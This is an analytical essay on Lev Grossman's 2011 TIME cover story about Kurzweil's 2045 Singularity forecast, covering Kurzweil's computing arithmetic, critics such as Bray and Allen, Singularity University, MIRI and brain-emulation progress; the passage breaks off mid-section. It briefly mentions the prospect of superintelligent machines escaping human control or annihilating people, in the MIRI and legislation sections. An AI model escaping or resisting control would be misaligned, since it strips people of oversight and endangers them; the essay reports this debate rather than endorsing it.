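# Lev Grossman's "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal" (TIME, February 2011) and the fate of its forecasts

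## What did the article claim, and how did Kurzweil arrive at 2045?

"2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal" is a magazine article about the Singularity, a forecast that machines will far surpass human intelligence and transform human life. Time (2011) published it online on 10 February 2011 and put it on the cover of the 21 February print issue, as the Foresight Institute noted in *Time magazine cover article on the Singularity*. Its writer, Lev Grossman, was a novelist and the magazine's book critic.

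Most of the article concerns Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who was then 62. Kurzweil had sold a software company while still a student at MIT, built the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind, and worked on music synthesizers and speech recognition. He held 39 patents and a National Medal of Technology. He had also been publishing forecasts for twenty years, and the date in the headline comes from his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicted that the Singularity would arrive in 2045.

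### From a game show to the Founding Fathers

Grossman opens in February 1965, when the 17-year-old Kurzweil played a short piano piece on the television show *I've Got a Secret*. A computer Kurzweil had built composed the piece, and the panel had to guess what was odd about it. The episode matters to Grossman because making art was thought to require a self.

The article's argument proceeds in steps, each depending on the last. Computers are getting faster at an increasing rate. If that continues, a computer might one day do whatever a brain does when it thinks. If it can do that, progress need not stop at the human level, and the machines would take over their own development from slower human engineers. Grossman spends little time defending these steps (after the opening premise he writes "True? True."). He then lists what might come next: people merge with the machines, the machines help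 to cure old age, people move their minds into software, or the machines wipe everyone out. Each outcome ends with a species that nobody in 2011 would recognize as human, and the article calls this transformation the Singularity. The Next Web's *The Singularity hits mainstream, but what more have we learned?* (2011) credited Grossman with calling it "a rupture in the fabric of human history", but those words do not occur in the body of his article.

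Grossman asks readers to take this as "a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth". He covers Kurzweil's growth curves, the movement around him, including its university and institute, and research on ageing before turning to objections. The biologist Dennis Bray argues that living cells are far more complex than circuits. Grossman adds questions that no engineer could settle: whether a machine that talks like a person would be conscious, whether a scanned copy of a mind is still the same person, and who would decide who gets to be immortal. Kurzweil concedes that nobody can know what a highly advanced AI would choose to do, but he still opposes banning the technology, arguing that a ban would require a totalitarian state and drive the work underground.

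Grossman ends the article without committing to Kurzweil's forecast. He writes that in a hundred years Kurzweil and his allies could be the Founding Fathers of the 22nd century, still alive to take the credit, or their ideas could look as dated as Disney's Tomorrowland. Either way, he praises them for taking the future seriously.

### What Good and Vinge had already argued

The idea of machines designing better machines is much older than Kurzweil's book. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one. Good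 called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

Grossman ends the quotation there, but Good's sentence continues with the proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An essay in Gizmodo points out that writers on the Singularity almost always omit this proviso, along with the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Grossman does raise the danger elsewhere in the article, but as his own worry rather than as a condition in the founding text. Good also thought that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and Kurzweil's timetable sets a date for meeting that requirement.

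The word "singularity" came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist who borrowed it from astrophysics, where it means a point at which the rules of physics fail. NASA's *Vision 21* proceedings list Vinge among four keynote speakers at a symposium in March 1993, and Grossman quotes his forecast there that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge (1993), in *The coming technological Singularity*, the paper behind the talk, described several routes to superhuman intelligence, including biological improvement of the brain and very close links between people and computers. He based the date largely on the steady progress of computer hardware. He also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, as History of Information quotes in *Vernor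 Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*.

Vinge and Kurzweil worked from the same kind of evidence, but Kurzweil's date is later, partly because they were dating different events. Vinge meant the arrival of a superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil expected machines to match people by the end of the 2020s and placed the Singularity about sixteen years after that.

### The law of accelerating returns

Around 1980, by Grossman's account, Kurzweil wanted to know when the world would be ready for his inventions, so he began to chart the pace of technology. He knew Moore's law, which holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but he plotted the computing power that $1,000 buys. It too doubled every couple of years. The curve held when he extended it back to 1900, through the vacuum tubes and electromechanical relays that preceded transistors. He found similar curves for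 the price of memory, the cost of sequencing DNA and the number of Internet hosts. He named the pattern the law of accelerating returns, under which technological progress is exponential, not linear.

Kurzweil (2004) gave a mechanism for this growth in *Kurzweil's Law*, but the article leaves it out. Each generation of tools helps engineers build the next; for example, they design new chips on existing computers. Any single technique follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. By then a successor is usually in use somewhere. When engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further, transistors were already sold in portable radios. Kurzweil therefore expected growth to outlast Moore's law.

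Kurzweil also made the stronger claim, which Grossman leaves out, that the rate of exponential growth itself rises, because people put more resources into improving computing as it becomes more useful. He estimated that doublings came every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years around 1950, and about every year by 2004. Grossman writes that computers are "getting faster faster", but that is true of any exponential curve, since each doubling adds more than the one before even when doublings come at fixed intervals.

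From the curves Grossman reports three dated forecasts:

- By the mid-2020s, people will have successfully reverse-engineered the human brain, that is, worked out how it functions well enough to reproduce it in a computer.
- By the end of the 2020s, computers will be capable of human-level intelligence.
- In 2045 the Singularity arrives. The quantity of artificial intelligence created in that year will be about a billion times the sum of all the human intelligence that existed in 2011.

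These dates match what Kurzweil had published. In a Q&A about his book, he expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and the hardware and software for human-level AI by the end of that decade. But in Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he gave 2029 as the date for completing the reverse-engineering of the brain and said he had been "quite consistent on this date".

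### Working through the billion

The billion looks like a figure of speech, but it is the result of a short calculation in the third chapter of the book. Kurzweil estimates that a computer needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do the work of one human brain. He rounds the world's population up to 10¹⁰ people. All human brains together then come to

10¹⁶ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁶ calculations per second.

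Kurzweil projects that by the mid-2040s, a $1,000 computer will perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, matching the computing capacity of all human brains combined. He also assumes that the world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, enough for 10¹² ÷ 10³ = 10⁹ such machines. The computers built each year would therefore have a billion times the computing capacity of humanity.

The same method gives an earlier milestone in the early 2030s, when $1,000 should buy at least 10¹⁷ calculations per second and a trillion dollars' worth of computing would match all living brains. Kurzweil does not call this the Singularity because it does "not yet correspond to a profound expansion of our intelligence". The research group AI Impacts reconstructed the argument step by step in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and found this the weak point, because nothing in the calculation explains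 why matching all living brains in the 2030s would leave life much as it was while exceeding them a billionfold in the 2040s would overturn it. That criticism seems right, since the calculation estimates only when a given amount of computing power will be available, and Kurzweil chose which amount to call the Singularity.

AI Impacts also observes that he counts only the machines built in a year, although a comparison with living people should include all the machines in use. That makes little difference if computers last only a few years. Software matters more, and Kurzweil included the brain forecast in his timetable because he accepts that raw computing power is not enough. He expected brain-equivalent hardware for $1,000 by around 2020 and the software about a decade later. He based the software date on exponential improvement in brain scanning. But AI Impacts notes that he never estimates,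 in years, how that progress compares with progress in hardware, so the software could arrive well after the hardware.

The estimate for a single brain matters less than it seems to. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book, also gives a figure of 10¹⁹ for simulating every neuron in detail. Using that figure would cut the billion to a million. A factor of a thousand is ten doublings, so with yearly doubling, reaching a billion would take another decade.

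### Why the doubling time has to shrink

The speed of the doublings matters far more. A reader with only the article would assume one every two years or so. At that pace, the 34 years from 2011 to 2045 allow 17 doublings, which multiply computing power by about 131,000. For $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in 2045, it would have needed to buy almost 10²¹ in 2011. That is enough for some 76,000 human brains by Kurzweil's own estimate, and far more than $1,000 could buy at the time.

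The appendix supplies what is missing. Kurzweil starts from two assumptions: computing power is proportional to the stock of knowledge about building computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. Together they produce ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. He then adds that the resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially. Knowledge now grows at a rate that itself rises exponentially, and the solution is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent is another exponential. Fitted to twentieth-century machines, with S for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, it reads

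S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00).

The formula gives about 2 × 10¹² for 2011. The date for reaching 10²⁶ depends almost entirely on the doubling time after 2011.

| Doubling time after 2011 | What $1,000 buys in 2045 (calculations per second) | Year it buys 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at two years | about 3 × 10¹⁷ | about 2102 |
| Fixed at one year | about 4 × 10²² | about 2056 |
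| Shrinking, by Kurzweil's formula | about 2 × 10²⁴ | about 2049 |

At a constant rate of one doubling a year, the computer that equals the human race would arrive more than a decade after 2045. Kurzweil's formula shortens the doubling time from roughly a year in 2011 to about eight months in 2045, but the appendix still gives 2049 for that computer, while the chapter says "mid-2040s." The four-year difference hardly matters in a forecast of this kind, though it does suggest that 2045 is more approximate than its fame implies.

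Grossman's closing paragraph leaves out the same acceleration. He repeats Kurzweil's comparison of a cell phone with the computer Kurzweil used at MIT 40 years earlier. The phone was a millionth of the price and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold gain in price-performance. Grossman invites readers to "flip that forward 40 years", but in an interview published by the Computer History Museum (2013), Kurzweil expected the next billionfold gain to take 25 years.

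The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that ever-shorter doublings quickly lead to absurdity. He is criticizing a related claim, that the world would make twenty years' worth of progress (at the pace of 2000) in fourteen years and then the same again in seven. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Kurzweil's formula avoids this problem because a double exponential is finite at every date. The appendix also considers equations that reach infinity at a fixed moment, but Kurzweil sets them aside because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. His curve has no break in 2045, and he compares the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that is difficult to see past.

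### The date in the headline

In the article, 2045 is the year machine intelligence reaches a certain quantity. Kurzweil's arithmetic does not concern death, and the body of the article never gives 2045 as the year of immortality. Grossman comes closest when he writes that Kurzweil and many others take seriously the idea that many people alive at the time "will wind up being functionally immortal", but he gives no year. The subheading on Time's contents page omits immortality and refers to the moment "when humans and machines merge". *TIME's report on our robotic future*, a digest published the same week by The Week, gave 2045 as the year by which the human species may become obsolete.

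The headline has a basis in the text. Grossman describes Kurzweil's plan as an "attempted handoff", in which people stay alive until the Singularity, and then superintelligent machines with advanced nanotechnology will deal with ageing, or people will move their minds into computers and robots. Anyone who reaches 2045 might then live indefinitely. The plan treats the Singularity as a means to very long life but leaves open how soon afterwards it would work. Kurzweil has given a different year when dating longer life directly. At the South by Southwest festival in 2024, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he said that by 2029 a diligent person would get back a full year of life expectancy for each year lived, a threshold called longevity escape velocity.

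Kurzweil has kept the 2045 date but changed what he predicts will happen then. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* reports his prediction that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold that year by merging with AI. In Penguin's description of his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, brains are connected directly to AI and intelligence increases a millionfold.

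The word "functionally", which the headline omits, also matters. A review in The New York Review of Books explains that immortality in Kurzweil's sense means storing the information in a brain as a "mind file" and running it on other hardware when the body fails. The reviewer doubts that such a file would be the person who had died. Kurzweil grants that software does not necessarily last forever, and that there are "formidable obstacles to its enduring very long at all".

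## How far did the article carry the idea, and what became of the movement?

In early 2011 Time distributed about 3.3 million copies a week in the United States. MediaPost's *Magazine Circulation Suffered in 2011* lists audited averages of 3,314,946 for the second half of 2010 and 3,298,390 for the second half of 2011, and the Singularity issue came out between those periods. The American figure understates the story's reach. *Isn't It Time to Focus on the Real Future?* reports that Time also put the story on the cover of its European, Asian and South Pacific editions. That piece is a critical commentary from the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that follows the politics of human biotechnology.

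Nearly all of the American copies went to subscribers. The trade magazine Masthead (2010) put Time's newsstand sales at an average of 72,164 copies an issue, about 2% of circulation. A portrait of Steve Jobs, one of the three best-selling covers of that period, sold 93,300. If the Singularity cover had sold as well, it would have added about 21,000 copies to a circulation of more than three million, so the headline can't have much affected how many people received the article. Most of those people had not gone looking for the subject, unlike the buyers of Kurzweil's book.

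Time's website was also growing quickly. *Gibbs takes over a troubled Time magazine* (Matsa, 2013), a Pew Research Center note, reports about 5 million unique monthly visitors in 2010 and 7.7 million in 2011. Those figures cover the whole site, so they cannot show how many people read Grossman's article or whether it contributed to the rise. There appears to be no public sales figure for the Singularity issue and no survey of its effect on opinion, so any claim about the article's influence has to rest on who wrote about it and what they wrote.

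The Next Web announced on the day of publication that the Singularity had "hit mainstream", though it conceded that the article contained nothing new for anyone who had been paying attention. Large publications had already covered the idea. The Center for Genetics and Society listed The New York Times in 2010, Newsweek in 2009 and Wired in 2008. Kurzweil's book had been a best seller in 2005, two documentaries about him were current when Grossman wrote, and USA Today had interviewed him that week. Newsweek was Time's closest rival among these publications, but its circulation fell from about 3.1 million in 2007 to 1.8 million in 2010, according to Inquirer Technology's *Newsweek had unique troubles as industry recovers* (2012). Time therefore enlarged an existing audience, perhaps by more than any single earlier piece had.

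### A forecast like the weather

Grossman did more to make the idea respectable than to develop it. Early in the article he tells readers that the Singularity sounds like science fiction but isn't, "no more than a weather forecast is science fiction". He expects an "intellectual gag reflex" and asks readers to suppress it, because the idea "rewards sober, careful evaluation". The next paragraph describes a university hosted by NASA, sponsorship from Google and a talk by Google's co-founder Larry Page. A little later, but still before presenting Kurzweil's growth curves, Grossman cites Bill Gates, who called Kurzweil the best person he knew at predicting the future of artificial intelligence.

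The comparison with the weather is weaker than it sounds, because meteorologists can check each day's forecast the next day and learn how often they are wrong. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 concerns a single unprecedented event, and until then only his intermediate dates can be tested. The comparison still served Grossman's purpose, which was to show that the subject deserved attention. The Foresight Institute, The Next Web and the libertarian magazine Reason all reprinted the passage.

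Grossman also kept some distance from the Singularity's followers, whom he called Singularitarians. He described the atmosphere at their conference as "a curious blend of Davos and UFO convention". He granted that some people came to the Singularity as they would to a freak show, but thought they stayed because there was more to it than they had expected. He insisted that the Singularity is "not a fringe idea", which is in some tension with his description of the Singularitarians as a "small but intense" group whose view of the world separates them from most of humanity. Both could be true if outsiders were taking the idea more seriously than the size of the movement suggested, and his evidence for that is the sponsors he names.

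### Pleased insiders and unconvinced subscribers

People already close to the subject mostly welcomed the article. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, called the coverage "prominent and generally favorable". Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity* took a more amused tone. Its writer, who had reported from Singularity conferences for years, saw the cover in a Puerto Rico airport. He concluded that a topic on the front of "stodgy old Time" must be mainstream, unless it was already past its peak.

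Some who followed the debate online were surprised by how positive Grossman had been, and glad that he mentioned friendly AI, the goal of building advanced machines that are well disposed toward people. They were less happy with the objections he chose, such as the comparison with the Rapture, because they thought there were better ones to Kurzweil's version of the Singularity. Grossman also wrote that many Singularitarians were not "Kurzweilians" but didn't explain how they differed. The Next Web gave the example of Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute, who saw an unfriendly machine intelligence as a threat to humanity. The site thought Grossman had left out this pessimistic camp because it would frighten readers he meant to inspire. That is a little unfair, since the article does mention that machines might annihilate people, though it gives this far less room than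 life extension.

The Center for Genetics and Society was hostile, calling the Singularity a mixture of scientific speculation and doomsday fantasy, "spiced with dreams of immortality", and Kurzweil a talented inventor and "an absolute master of publicity". Its main complaint was that a prediction had attracted so much money and excitement while present problems lacked attention. This complaint would stand even if Kurzweil's dates proved correct.

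Time (2011) printed ten letters about the article in its issue of 14 March, six of them from outside the United States. The only plainly hopeful one came from a reader in Scotland who wanted the superintelligent computer to cure greed, poverty, disease and religion. The most common objection was that a machine would lack human qualities such as emotion, spirit, intuition, compassion or a soul, and one correspondent in South Africa wrote that human beings "are not their brains". A New Yorker asked where a growing population would be in 2045 if farming and environmental practice failed to keep pace with technology, and a reader in New Jersey thought people might have destroyed their habitat by then. The New Jersey reader also asked why anyone should live forever, and a woman in Illinois asked what would be left for people to do.

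None of the ten letter writers disputed the growth curves. A correspondent in Dublin, who accused the magazine of wasting readers' time "on magic", found the evidence for Moore's law compelling and objected only to the leap from computing power to consciousness. The reader from New York also had no objection to Kurzweil's exponential theories. Editors choose which letters to print, so these ten cannot represent three million subscribers. They do suggest that Grossman explained the arithmetic clearly, but that it was not enough to persuade these readers. A reader in Milan objected to the article's treatment of the idea, writing that Time could highlight a hot hypothesis but should not cover "this nonsense as if it were truth".

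### Singularity University

The movement Grossman described had two institutions, Singularity University and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Kurzweil helped found the first and announced it in 2009 at TED, a conference in California. Scientific American's *Singularity University* reported that about 40 students would live in dormitories at NASA's Ames campus in Silicon Valley during the first session, and that the founders hoped for 120 the following summer. Kurzweil, the university's chancellor, said students would apply fast-growing technologies to health, poverty and democratization. By 2011 the university offered courses for graduate students and executives.

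Singularity University's lasting business was teaching executives. Its flagship graduate program was once free to students, and Google was among its backers. The organization later became a California benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and expanded its conferences and executive courses. By 2019 a week at its California campus cost $14,500, and the graduate program had become a $30,000 startup program with two three-week sessions in person and a year of online networking. Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* reported these prices, and also that some alumni credited the programs with helping them think more expansively while others found them over-hyped.

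In February 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published a critical investigation that covered past accusations against people connected with the organization and reported that Google had withdrawn funding and 14 staff had lost their jobs. The chief executive replied within two days in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (Nail, 2018). He wrote that many of the accusations concerned a predecessor and people who had since left, and that outside audits had found the organization's employment practices compliant. Nail confirmed that Google had cut its support for the flagship program but gave a different order of events. He said the organization had decided months earlier to suspend and redesign the program, and that this decision had both prompted Google's cut and left the 14 people without work.

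Nail's version may explain the layoffs, but the company's decline continued. In November 2019 Bloomberg reported that Nail was leaving after eight years and that the company would cut about 60 jobs, according to a person familiar with the plans. By then the company had lost an annual Google grant and faced allegations of sexual assault, embezzlement and discrimination. Many of the affected workers learned the news while attending a company summit in Athens.

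Singularity University survived as an education company for managers. In August 2025 it launched online courses, beginning with an "Exponential Primer" taught by its other founder, Peter Diamandis (Singularity University, 2025). It now offers executive education, custom programs and global events, and claims more than 15,000 alumni from over 100 countries. It is not accredited as a university, according to the encyclopedia entry *Singularity Group*. It teaches how to respond to rapid technological change, a subject that doesn't depend on a predicted date for the end of human civilization and is much easier to sell to companies than such a prediction.

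### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

The Singularity Institute moved much further from where it stood when Grossman wrote about it. MIRI, as the institute is now called, dates its founding to 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky set it up with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky concluded that such an AI would not share human values unless someone worked out how to instill them. The institute turned most of its research to that problem, now called alignment.

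The institute was better known to outsiders for the Singularity Summit, the annual conference it had founded with Kurzweil. The 2010 meeting in San Francisco, which Grossman describes, drew computer scientists, neuroscientists, an expert on cognition in gray parrots and the magician and debunker James Randi. Advocates of floating cities handed out pamphlets, and an android chatted with visitors. Life extension was the most discussed topic after AI. Grossman gives the institute's concern with safety one sentence, saying that the institute wanted to make sure AI was friendly as well as to see it developed.

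That broad gathering of enthusiasts did not stay together long. In December 2012, less than two years after the cover story, Singularity University bought the Summit. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organizations, and on 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". Because the sale required the change, it was not simply a retreat from the word "Singularity", but the neutral new name did fit a new strategy. The institute had also handed its training in rational thinking to a separate organization. A month later, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described a shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

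For several years that research consisted of foundational mathematics and workshops to draw other people into it. In 2017 MIRI's leaders began to worry that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and by 2020 they doubted that their own work or anyone else's would succeed in time. After the success of ChatGPT in 2023 created a public audience for warnings about the danger, MIRI moved much of its effort into reaching that audience. MIRI was founded to hasten the arrival of superintelligence but is now one of the main campaigners against building it. It holds that the default outcome of building superintelligence is human extinction and that the only reasonable response is "to stop AI development altogether" until someone solves alignment.

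The campaign has reached a general audience of its own. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that the book was an immediate best seller, that people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio praised it, and that a congressman held it up in the House in January 2026. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), an update introducing its new channel for AI news and analysis, also listed television appearances and an event at Yale on whether to ban superintelligence.

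MIRI has also drafted the treaty it wants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities while people keep access to current, safe applications. The draft is narrower than the kind of ban Kurzweil opposed in 2011, which answers part of his objection, but a halt would still have to stop developers who wanted to carry on in secret.

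Legislators have since taken up the idea, and in September 2026 Time covered bills in the United States and Britain that would prohibit superintelligent AI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the bills to growing fears that powerful systems would escape human control, a danger the 2011 cover story had discussed in a few sentences.

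## Which skeptics did the article quote, and how have their objections held up?

The only skeptic Grossman names and quotes is the Cambridge biologist Dennis Bray. Grossman writes that "a lot of people" think the Singularity is nonsense, a Silicon Valley version of the Rapture (the evangelical belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven), and that its chief promoter backs outrageous claims with pseudoscience. He quotes nobody making that case. Bray gets three sentences, and Kurzweil gets a reply. Grossman then brings in a neuroscientist whose predictions were bolder than Kurzweil's, which makes Kurzweil look moderate. Reason understandably found the article "pretty respectful" of the Singularity's proponents.

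Another critic, the science writer John Horgan, had debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit and attacked the movement in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. Horgan complained that The New York Times had treated the Singularity as credible because accomplished people believed in it, and Grossman's appeal to Google and Bill Gates is open to the same complaint. Horgan also disputed Kurzweil's argument that the brain must be manageable because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. He saw neuroscience and genetics uncovering ever deeper complexity.

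The biologist PZ Myers criticized the genome argument in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). He argued that a genome starts a process whose later steps add information, so the size of the starting instructions doesn't limit how complex the result can be. Myers compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in a processor and claims to know how much information went into the software that runs on it.

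### Proteins and bits

Bray made his case at the 2010 summit in a talk called "What Cells Can Do That Robots Can't". Cells do much of their work with proteins. After a cell makes a protein, chemical reactions can modify it, for instance by attaching a small group of atoms at a particular site, and the protein can also join different structures in different parts of the cell. These possibilities multiply, so a protein with twenty sites, each either modified or not, has about a million (2²⁰) possible forms. Bray concluded that this "combinatorial explosion of states" gives living cells an almost infinite capacity to store information about their past and present and a unique capacity to prepare for future events, and that electronic circuits have nothing comparable.

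The number of states alone isn't enough to support the argument. Twenty bits of computer memory also have 2²⁰ states, so a computer needs only twenty bits to record which of its million forms a protein molecule has taken. It is harder to find out which states affect a neuron's behavior, how quickly one changes into another, and how the surrounding tissue influences them. Researchers have to measure these things in living cells.

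Kurzweil told Grossman that critics who accuse him of underestimating biology are "underestimating the power of exponential growth". This answers the quantitative part of Bray's objection, because at one doubling a year even a millionfold underestimate would delay the forecast by only about twenty years. But a faster computer doesn't show researchers what the proteins in a synapse are doing.

Kurzweil's book contains a more direct answer, which *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reprints. He argued that digital computers can simulate analog processes to any desired accuracy, and that researchers already had realistic models of neurons. He added that a brain region often processes information in a simpler way than its individual neurons do. If so, a model could leave out much of the chemistry Bray described, though nobody yet knows how much. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli,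 Schons and colleagues (2025) describe the question of which biological details a faithful copy needs as central and unresolved.

### What Bray expected machines to do

In March 2011, a month after the cover story, Bray set out his view more fully in *Brain vs. Machine*, which separates what machines can do from how closely they resemble brains. He was optimistic about what they can do. Computers still struggled with conversation, human-level vision and common sense, but he thought it rash to call any particular function permanently out of reach. He agreed that within a decade machines could match human performance in any specified intellectual task, except for sentience, "which no one has any idea how to install into a machine".

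So the article's one named skeptic, Bray, was more optimistic here than Kurzweil, who didn't expect human-level AI until the end of the 2020s. Bray's standard was lower, since a machine that can learn any task it is given need not handle all of them together the way a person does. But AI had not come close to meeting that standard when his ten-year forecast ended in 2021.

Bray thought science was "still in the dark ages" when it came to copying a functional human brain. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, contains hundreds of kinds of protein, and he considered it fatuous to represent one with a single line of code. Such a model leaves out the growth and shrinkage of synapses during learning, the turnover of their molecules, and the effects of hormones, blood flow and glial cells (brain cells other than neurons). A brain also takes years of development and learning to mature. Without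 an equivalent process, Bray wrote, a network of any size would be "just another electric doll". He allowed that perhaps none of this would matter, because machines might overtake people without anyone having modeled the brain in detail. He objected mostly to Kurzweil's proposed route, which Kurzweil had dated to the mid-2020s.

### The virtual human brain

Henry Markram, the bolder neuroscientist in Grossman's article, hoped to have a complete virtual human brain running in ten years. His Blue Brain Project in Lausanne had simulated one column of a rat's cortex, about 10,000 neurons. Even Kurzweil was doubtful, for a reason similar to Bray's. He thought someone would have to educate the finished brain, and nobody knew how long that would take.

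Markram got to try on a much larger scale in 2013, when the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which he founded and directed. He said it could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* describes what followed. In 2014 Markram and two fellow executives cut much of the research on cognition, and more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest. The board replaced the three executives with a larger group in 2015. The project received €607 million of a promised €1 billion and closed in September 2023 without simulating a whole human brain. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," said Yves Frégnac, a cognitive scientist and member of the project.

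Some of those bits were useful. The project's researchers mapped about 200 brain regions, built a model of part of the hippocampus with some 5 million neurons, and began a trial of personalized brain models for epilepsy surgery that recruited 356 people. EBRAINS, the research platform that succeeded the project, says in *Independent expert report* that the experts concluded the project had "significantly advanced neuroscience". That can be true even though the project missed the goal that made it famous.

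Blue Brain ran until the end of 2024. Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* lists a final tally of 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses. That is 7,000 times the 10,000 neurons Grossman reported, or about one doubling a year for just under fourteen years. Kurzweil accused his critics of underestimating this kind of growth. But the simulated brain grew much faster than knowledge of the real one. Most of the work concerned the mouse, and software generated the neurons and their connections from whatever data existed. In Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, the team explains that its models capture average information and are "not exact digital twins of a specific brain". It used simplified models for less studied areas.

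### How much of a brain anyone has mapped

To copy a particular brain, researchers need to know how its neurons are connected. They preserve the dead tissue chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from slice to slice. Software does most of the tracing, and people correct its errors. The result is a map of the connections, called a connectome. The largest complete connectomes come from fruit flies. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain) presented a map of a male fly's central nervous system, including its brain, made by Google, the HHMI Janelia research campus and partners. The map covers all 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues found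 only fragments of connectomes.

| Animal | Largest region mapped down to its synapses | Neurons | Share of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly (male) | Whole central nervous system | 166,000 | All |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimeter of visual cortex | About 120,000, few of them fully checked | About 0.2% |
| Human | About 1 cubic millimeter of temporal cortex | 104 fully checked, among about 16,000 identified cells | About 0.00007% |

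A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues put the recent cost of reconstructing a neuron in larval zebrafish at roughly $100. Even at that price, a human connectome would cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes.

A wiring diagram also leaves out how strongly and how quickly neurons act on one another, so researchers have to record living brains as well. No one has yet simultaneously recorded the individual electrical pulses of more than 90% of any animal's neurons. In mice, researchers can follow about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, but usually too slowly to detect single pulses.

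Simulations have gone furthest in small animals. Models built on the fly connectome predict how neurons respond in the circuits for feeding and grooming, and models of the roundworm *C. elegans* reproduce some basic behaviors. Teams have also run simulations close to the size of a human brain on large clusters of processors, but these were feasibility tests with simplified neurons. They couldn't have used a real person's wiring, because nobody has a human connectome.

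Zanichelli and colleagues also provide the best test of Kurzweil's reply to Bray. They estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which a single advanced chip can now deliver. Exponential growth has provided the computing speed, as Kurzweil said it would, but no one has copied a mouse brain. Memory is still a constraint, because the model needs one or two terabytes and the chip holds 288 gigabytes. The more fundamental limit they identify is a shortage of data about how real neurons behave.

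The forecast that people would reverse-engineer the human brain by the mid-2020s has therefore failed. Neuroscientists also lack the brain's working principles, at least in a form that lets them build a working brain, so the forecast fails even if Kurzweil meant those principles rather than a map of every neuron. He has sometimes given 2029 as the date for the same milestone, which leaves three years to get from a cubic millimeter to the whole brain.

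The machines that now write software and prove theorems were built differently. Engineers start a language model as a network of adjustable numbers set at random. They have it predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text and nudge the numbers after each error. Further training rewards answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. Engineers call the result a neural network, but in 2011 Bray had already described the likeness between such programs and biology as "purely superficial".

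Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well. But if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would probably make up an answer, whereas a true copy of the writer's brain would remember the event or say that it couldn't.

### Allen and Greaves on the "complexity brake"

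The strongest objection to Kurzweil's timetable appeared eight months after the cover story. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain research institute in Seattle, published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in Technology Review in October 2011 with his colleague Mark Greaves. They granted that a singularity might happen one day, but thought it would be "a very long time coming".

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lays out Allen and Greaves's reasoning. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and they saw three ways to get the software. Scientists could work out in detail how the brain produces thought, they could duplicate a brain without fully understanding it, or programmers could build something equivalent from scratch.

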